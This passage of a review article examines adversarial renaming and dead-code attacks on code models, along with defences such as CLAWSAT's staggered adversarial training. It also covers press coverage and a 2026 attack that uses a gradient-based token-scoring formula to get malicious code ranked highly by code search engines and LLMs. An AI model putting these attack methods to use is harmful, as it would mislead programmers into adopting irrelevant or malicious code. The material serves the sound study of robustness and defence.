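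$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(P, P_{\text{rand}}) + \ell(P_{\text{rand}}, P_{\text{adv}})\right], \qquad P_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{P'}\, \ell(P, P')$$

where P is the original program, P_rand the randomly edited version and P_adv the attacked one. For a pair of versions with vectors h₁ and h₂, the contrastive loss is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\log\frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(h_1,h_2)/T)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\operatorname{sim}(h_i,h_k)/T)}$$

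Here "sim" is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and k runs over everything else in the batch. The constant T controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose T is 0.5 and the batch contains one other program, whose similarity to both versions is 0.1. If the two versions have a similarity of 0.9, the loss is about 0.18. If an attacker finds an edit that lowers this similarity to 0.3, the loss rises to about 0.51, and training pulls the two vectors back together.

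To see what this stage achieves by itself, Jia and colleagues froze the pre-trained part and trained only the part that generates the answer. On Python summaries, their model's F1 under attack was 19.05, compared with 15.47 for ContraCode, and the two did equally well on clean programs. When they let fine-tuning change the whole model, the advantage in Python shrank to a point or less with both ordinary and adversarial training, because fine-tuning had largely overwritten what the model learned in pre-training.

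Their remedy is staggered adversarial training. The trainer first goes through all the data without attacks, then makes a second pass, attacking each batch and retraining on the result. Ordinary adversarial training attacks every batch as it goes along. The best schedule ran the second pass once per epoch. It also left the weights closer to their pre-trained values. For CLAWSAT's encoder on the summary task, the distance was 233, compared with 323 after ordinary adversarial training and 208 after training without attacks.

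### Where the gains come from

Jia and colleagues tested four tasks: summarising Python functions, summarising Java functions, completing Python code, and detecting Java clones (pairs of programs that do the same thing). They describe the summaries as English descriptions, but the summarising task is probably function naming, because the datasets are the same as in the function-naming studies and the scores are similar. Each cell gives F1 on clean programs, then under attack.

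| Model | Python summaries | Java summaries | Python completion | Java clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | 33.33 / 26.16 | 38.42 / 29.89 | 56.72 / 53.89 | 67.20 / 64.35 |
| No pre-training, adversarial training | 33.03 / 32.20 | 37.81 / 34.86 | 55.40 / 55.34 | 66.12 / 65.84 |
| ContraCode | 36.28 / 28.97 | 41.37 / 33.01 | 57.70 / 54.83 | 69.25 / 68.86 |
| ContraCode, staggered training | 41.01 / 39.80 | 41.27 / 38.14 | 58.04 / 57.01 | 69.47 / 69.08 |
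| CLAWSAT | 42.12 / 40.70 | 41.77 / 38.80 | 58.80 / 57.21 | 69.73 / 69.25 |

Under attack, CLAWSAT scored 11.7 points higher than ContraCode on Python summaries and 5.8 points higher on Java summaries. In completion, it gained 1.1 points on clean programs and 2.4 under attack, and in clone detection it gained about half a point or less. These figures come from the paper's table, which is a better guide than the text because it lists averages over five runs. Some percentages in the text don't match it. For Python summaries, for instance, the text gives improvements of nearly 8% and 14.7%, where the table gives 5.8 and 11.7 points.

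The staggered schedule accounts for most of the improvement. When Jia and colleagues added it to ContraCode, they got more than 90% of CLAWSAT's gain under attack on Python summaries and nearly 90% on Java summaries. The adversarial third version added about a point or less in each case. They did not report staggered training on a model without pre-training, so it is unclear how much the schedule's benefit depends on preserving what the model learned in pre-training.

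It is also unclear whether the timing of the attacks causes the improvement. The staggered model trains on both the clean and the attacked version of every batch. If the ordinary adversarial training used only attacked examples, as Mądry and colleagues' formula implies, the staggered model also had more varied data and about twice as many updates per epoch. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same mixture of examples and number of updates.

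CLAWSAT's broader claim is that a code model can become more robust without losing accuracy. Its clean scores are at least as good as ContraCode's on all four tasks, which gives the claim some support. But the gain is large only for Python summaries, at 5.8 points, compared with 0.4 for Java summaries. Extra training examples may have helped more in Python because its dataset is smaller, though code completion used the same dataset and gained far less.

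The trade-off was often mild to begin with. Without pre-training, adversarial training lowered scores on clean programs by 0.3 to 1.3 points, and the retrained code2seq models in the STRATA study lost nothing. For ContraCode on Python summaries, Jia and colleagues report two different drops on clean programs after ordinary adversarial training, 3.5 points and 0.4 points. The size of the problem that staggered training solves depends on which figure is right.

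CLAWSAT's advantage also depends on the architecture. The main results use LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. On a transformer, the design behind current language models, CLAWSAT scored 36.39 on clean Python programs and 35.53 under attack, compared with 34.93 and 32.86 for ContraCode. Its lead under attack was 2.7 points, compared with 11.7 on the LSTM, partly because the transformer was less vulnerable to start with. Jia and colleagues nonetheless call the transformer results similar to the LSTM ones.

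In the main evaluation, the attacker edits only one site, using Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method instead of the group's own stronger AO+RS. In a separate test with more sites, CLAWSAT's F1 on Python summaries fell only to 38.10 with five edits, while ContraCode's fell to 25.14. The kind of edit used in fine-tuning mattered more. A model fine-tuned only on replacements, such as renamed variables, scored about 40 under attack, and one fine-tuned only on inserted statements scored about 35. Jia and colleagues did not test CLAWSAT against STRATA or any other attack that chooses its words without gradients, the kind of attack against which the earlier retrained model had failed.

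## Reception and later evidence

The group presented the 2021 paper as a poster at ICLR. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) list press coverage by MIT News, Wired and The Economist on their web page for the paper, *Generating adversarial programs*.

### In the press

MIT News' *Toward deep-learning models that can reason about code more like humans* reported that the model failed "a third of the time" after one edit and more than half of the time after five. These are evidently the Python attack success rates, so the article, like Srikant's defence slides, treats a share of name tokens as a share of programs. The two could differ widely. If 100 functions each have a three-token name, 30% of the tokens is 90, and errors in those 90 tokens could affect as few as 30 functions or as many as 90. The share of functions could fall below 30% only if the errors were concentrated in long names, so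 the article may well understate how many functions the attack affected.

In another respect, the article makes the attack sound more damaging than it was. The researchers attacked only the minority of functions that the model had already named perfectly, but a reader could easily suppose that the model was reliable before the attack.

Srikant also told MIT News that a hacker could make such models "predict anything". The experiments by Srikant and colleagues used untargeted attacks, in which the attacker pushes the model away from the right answer without choosing the wrong one. Springer and colleagues tried to force a chosen word into a prediction, as in the `identify` example, but they used a different attack on a different model.

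Wired's account is further from the paper. In the passages MIT News quotes, Wired describes an AI program "trained to verify that code will run safely", which a few changes can deceive "to create a harmful program". The model in the paper predicted function names. The edits also could not make a program harmful, because they do not change its behaviour; at most they could disguise a program that was already harmful. The description fits the group's 2018 malware study somewhat better, although the attacker in that study added system calls to Windows files rather than renaming variables.

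According to MIT News, Srikant discussed a new model that detects bugs and vulnerabilities planted in code in the Economist piece, but the 2021 paper contains no such detector. He may have been talking about another project, or MIT News's one-sentence description may be wrong. The paper's introduction does raise the subject of security, so the journalists did not invent that angle.

### Does being fooled show a lack of understanding?

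Srikant argued more broadly in the MIT News article that code models are not learning the intrinsic properties of programs, because if they were, they would be hard to fool, and they are easy to fool. The experiments support the claim that the models are easy to fool, for those the group tested. The claim that learning intrinsic properties would make them hard to fool needs more argument, because a model could learn a good deal about what programs do and still be easily misled by the names in them.

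One reason is that, in this task, variable names are useful evidence about a function's name, so copying `product` from the body of `computeProduct` was a sensible guess. An attacker who changes the variable replaces good evidence with misleading evidence, which might also fool a person in a hurry. Srikant and colleagues did not give the attacked programs to human readers, so there is no human error rate to compare with the model's. A fair comparison would also have to account for the search, since the attacker picks the most damaging word from a large vocabulary for one particular model, and nobody can run that search against a person.

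The inserted statements are better evidence for Srikant's view. Anyone who understands a function can see that printing an arbitrary word at the end, or adding a block of code that never runs, has nothing to do with its purpose. A model whose answer changes because of either is relying on something a competent reader would ignore.

Results on other tasks support a narrower conclusion than his. In the CLAWSAT experiments, one edit lowered the F1 score of the model without pre-training by 8.5 points on Java summaries but by only 2.9 on Java clone detection, where the right answer depends on what the two programs do, not on the names in them. Clone detection is also a yes-or-no question, which may make the answer harder to flip. So the attacks show that these models rely heavily on words that have no effect on the computation, but they don't show how much else the models have learned.

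In his 2023 doctoral thesis, which O'Reilly supervised, Srikant treats robustness as a baseline measure of how well models comprehend code, but also reports that programmers' brains encode information about code in a way similar to code models. O'Reilly co-authored the brain study, which appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. According to MIT Quest for Intelligence's *MIT researchers study response to reading computer code*, the study found this similarity in both the brain's language system and the multiple demand system, a network active in many kinds of difficult thinking. If the attacked models also carry this sort of information, they could be easy to fool and still have learned real properties of programs.

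In comments to MIT News, O'Reilly asked whether these models reason about code as people do and, if not, how researchers could make them do so. In a 2022 interview with MIT CSAIL Alliances, she said she believes she can learn which aspects of code a model has to account for by studying how people read it. A model might treat code like text if programmers read it with the brain's language system, but code might need a different kind of model if they read it more like mathematics. The group scanned 20 to 30 people who knew Python while they read either code or a written description of the same actions. Language seemed to play a smaller part than the researchers had expected, but O'Reilly hesitated to draw that conclusion from so small a sample.

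O'Reilly also acknowledged that other people might not care how a human reads code, as long as their algorithm understands it. At least in engineering, later developments have supported their view more than hers. General-purpose language models now do much of the work on code, and their designers did not need a theory of how programmers read. This does not establish whether such models are harder to mislead.

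Sijia Liu, the study's co-senior author, suggested to MIT News that attacking a model and retraining it on the results could help it understand a program's intent. The STRATA transfer result counts against this, because a model that had learned intent through retraining should have handled a new way of choosing variable names, and the retrained code2seq model mostly did not.

### What other researchers did with the idea

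By the middle of the decade, software engineers called the general method metamorphic testing. It can test a program even when nobody knows the right output. For example, a tester who doesn't know what sin(x) should be for a given x can still check that sin(π − x) gives the same value. For a code model, the tester edits the input program without changing its behaviour and checks that the model's answer stays the same. An adversarial attack also searches for the edit most likely to change the model's answer.

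Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, reviewed 45 such studies from 2019 to September 2024 and counted 121 different edits. Renaming appeared in 86.5% of the studies and dead code in 64.5%. These figures show how common the approach became, but they are weak evidence of the influence of O'Reilly's group, which used both edits after earlier researchers had. The review is sometimes imprecise about individual papers. For example, it says that Springer and colleagues rearranged statements, presumably referring to STRATA, but the STRATA attack renames variables.

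In their review, Asgari and colleagues agree with the 2021 paper on one point: a robustness test depends on how the tester applies the edits as well as on which edits are allowed. They want researchers to compare random, gradient-based and evolutionary searches on shared benchmarks, and to give margins of error and exact formulas for measures such as the attack success rate. The success rate in the 2021 paper can't be compared with the one Yefet and colleagues reported, which counts whole predictions, because the two papers use different formulas.

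Two other lines of work address limits of the 2021 attack. The first removes the need for access to the model's gradients. CodeAttack, which Jha and Reddy published in 2023, solves the site-selection problem by trial and error, querying the model to find the tokens whose replacement does the most damage. This requires a very large number of queries.

The other objection is that an edit must look natural to human readers as well as preserve the program's behaviour. Yang and colleagues based ALERT, an attack they published in 2022, on this objection. It is a fair criticism of the 2021 paper, whose budget limits the number of edits but not how strange the new words are. A reviewer would notice a parameter renamed `datetime` in a method that has nothing to do with dates. Naturalness matters most when an attacker has to get code past a person. An unnatural edit is nearly as useful as a natural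 one for finding out what a model relies on. Asgari and colleagues still list measuring naturalness and readability as future work.

### Renaming attacks on larger models

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) addressed both limits, using much larger models, in *Vulnerable Code Search*. They attacked code search engines, which turn every piece of code in their collection into a vector in advance. When a programmer types a query, the engine turns it into a vector too and lists the code whose vectors are most similar. The attacker tries to get irrelevant or malicious code ranked near the top for a particular query, and adds it to the collection through, for example, a fraudulent open-source repository.

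The attack renames functions and variables, and like the earlier gradient-based attacks it estimates the effect of each new word from a derivative. To replace a token t within a name, it picks the candidate t′ with the highest value of

$$(e_{t'}-e_t)^{\top}\sum_{i\in P_t}\nabla_i \;+\; 0.1\,\max_{q\in Q}\, e_q^{\top}e_{t'}$$

Here e is a token's embedding, P_t is the set of positions where t occurs in that name, and ∇_i is the derivative of the similarity between query and code with respect to the embedding at position i. The first term estimates how much the swap would raise the similarity. The second favours candidates that resemble a word in the query Q. A style rule requires the new name to have at least as many underscores or capital letters as the old one. The attack has no equivalent of k, so it does not have to choose its sites.

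In one example, the query is "fastest way to load data", but the code writes a table to a file. Renaming the code's function from `write_fits` to `load_fast` and changing other names raised its similarity to the query from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+, the small model used to compute the attack. On Nomic-embed-code, which is about 60 times larger, the similarity rose from 0.02 to 0.47. In every pairing of models that Wang and colleagues tried, an attack computed on one model raised the similarity on the other for 94% to 99% of examples. An attacker therefore needs only another model's weights, not the target's. Against one commercial model, Voyage-code-3, the transferred attack raised similarity by an average of 0.28 with 1,000 queries, while CodeAttack raised it by 0.05 with 10.8 million. However, Jha and Reddy designed CodeAttack for classification, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt it. For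 the comparison with full access to a model, they used the attack by Yefet and colleagues rather than the 2021 paper's AO+RS, so the study does not show how AO+RS would perform.

The largest drops came from a severe test in which, for each query, Wang and colleagues attacked 10% of the irrelevant code, all of it aimed at that one query. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct answer in first place, 1/2 for second place, and so on. Voyage-code-3's score fell from 87.1 to 9.5 (out of 100). In a milder test, 20 queries shared a collection of 500 snippets, with one attacked snippet aimed at each query. Nomic-embed-code's score fell from 81.2 to 66.8, but the correct answer was in the top five as often as before, so a programmer who looked past the first result would often still find the right code.

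Wang and colleagues also tested two large language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Each had to choose from a set of functions the one that matched a detailed description. The attacker altered two of the wrong functions, again using only CodeT5+. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged here over the five programming languages in the study.

| Wrong functions | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
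|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Full attack | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Attack without gradients | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| Attack without the preference for query words | 88.4 | 86.6 |
| Attack without the style rule | 90.4 | 91.4 |

A loss of about 17 points from two misleading candidates is substantial. Dropping the style rule made almost no difference to the embedding models, but the language models then recovered most of their accuracy, apparently because the odder names no longer misled them. This gives the naturalness objection a new basis, since natural-looking names, which Yang and colleagues wanted for the sake of human readers, also help mislead some models.

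Wang and colleagues conclude that current models rely more on superficial word-matching than on reasoning about meaning. This overstates the problem for the two language models, which both still chose correctly more than three times in four. Much of the loss can also be explained without a subtle weakness in the models. Without gradients, the attack does little more than fill the code with words like those in the query, and this version produced over 60% of the loss. A person skimming search results might also click on a mislabelled function, such as one named `load_fast` that doesn't load anything. In the function-naming experiments, by contrast, the model never saw the function's name. Neither language model is among the strongest of late 2026, and the loss on newer ones could be quite different.

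### Retraining a search model

The same study tested fine-tuning as a defence for CodeT5+. One version trained the model only to resist attacks, and the other combined this with ordinary search training. The last two columns show the average increase in similarity that an attack achieved, multiplied by 100, so lower values mean a stronger defence.

| Model | Correct answer in top five (%) | Attack computed on the original model | New attack on the fine-tuned model |
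|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0 | 39.90 | – |
| Robustness training only | 42.6 | −22.70 | 7.14 |
| Mixed training | 89.4 | 4.00 | 34.70 |

Training only for robustness worked, but the resulting search engine missed the right answer more often than not. Mixed training left the model almost as vulnerable as before to a new attack computed against the fine-tuned version, although the trade-off had seemed excellent against the original attack. The STRATA study's retraining experiment did not include a newly computed attack of this kind, so the near-complete recovery it reported may have been fragile.

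This is less damaging to the 2021 paper's defence, because Srikant and colleagues attacked their retrained models afresh and the success rate of AO+RS still fell by more than half. But their attacker could edit only one site, while the attacker in the search study could rename everything in the snippet. This difference may explain some of the gap between the two results.
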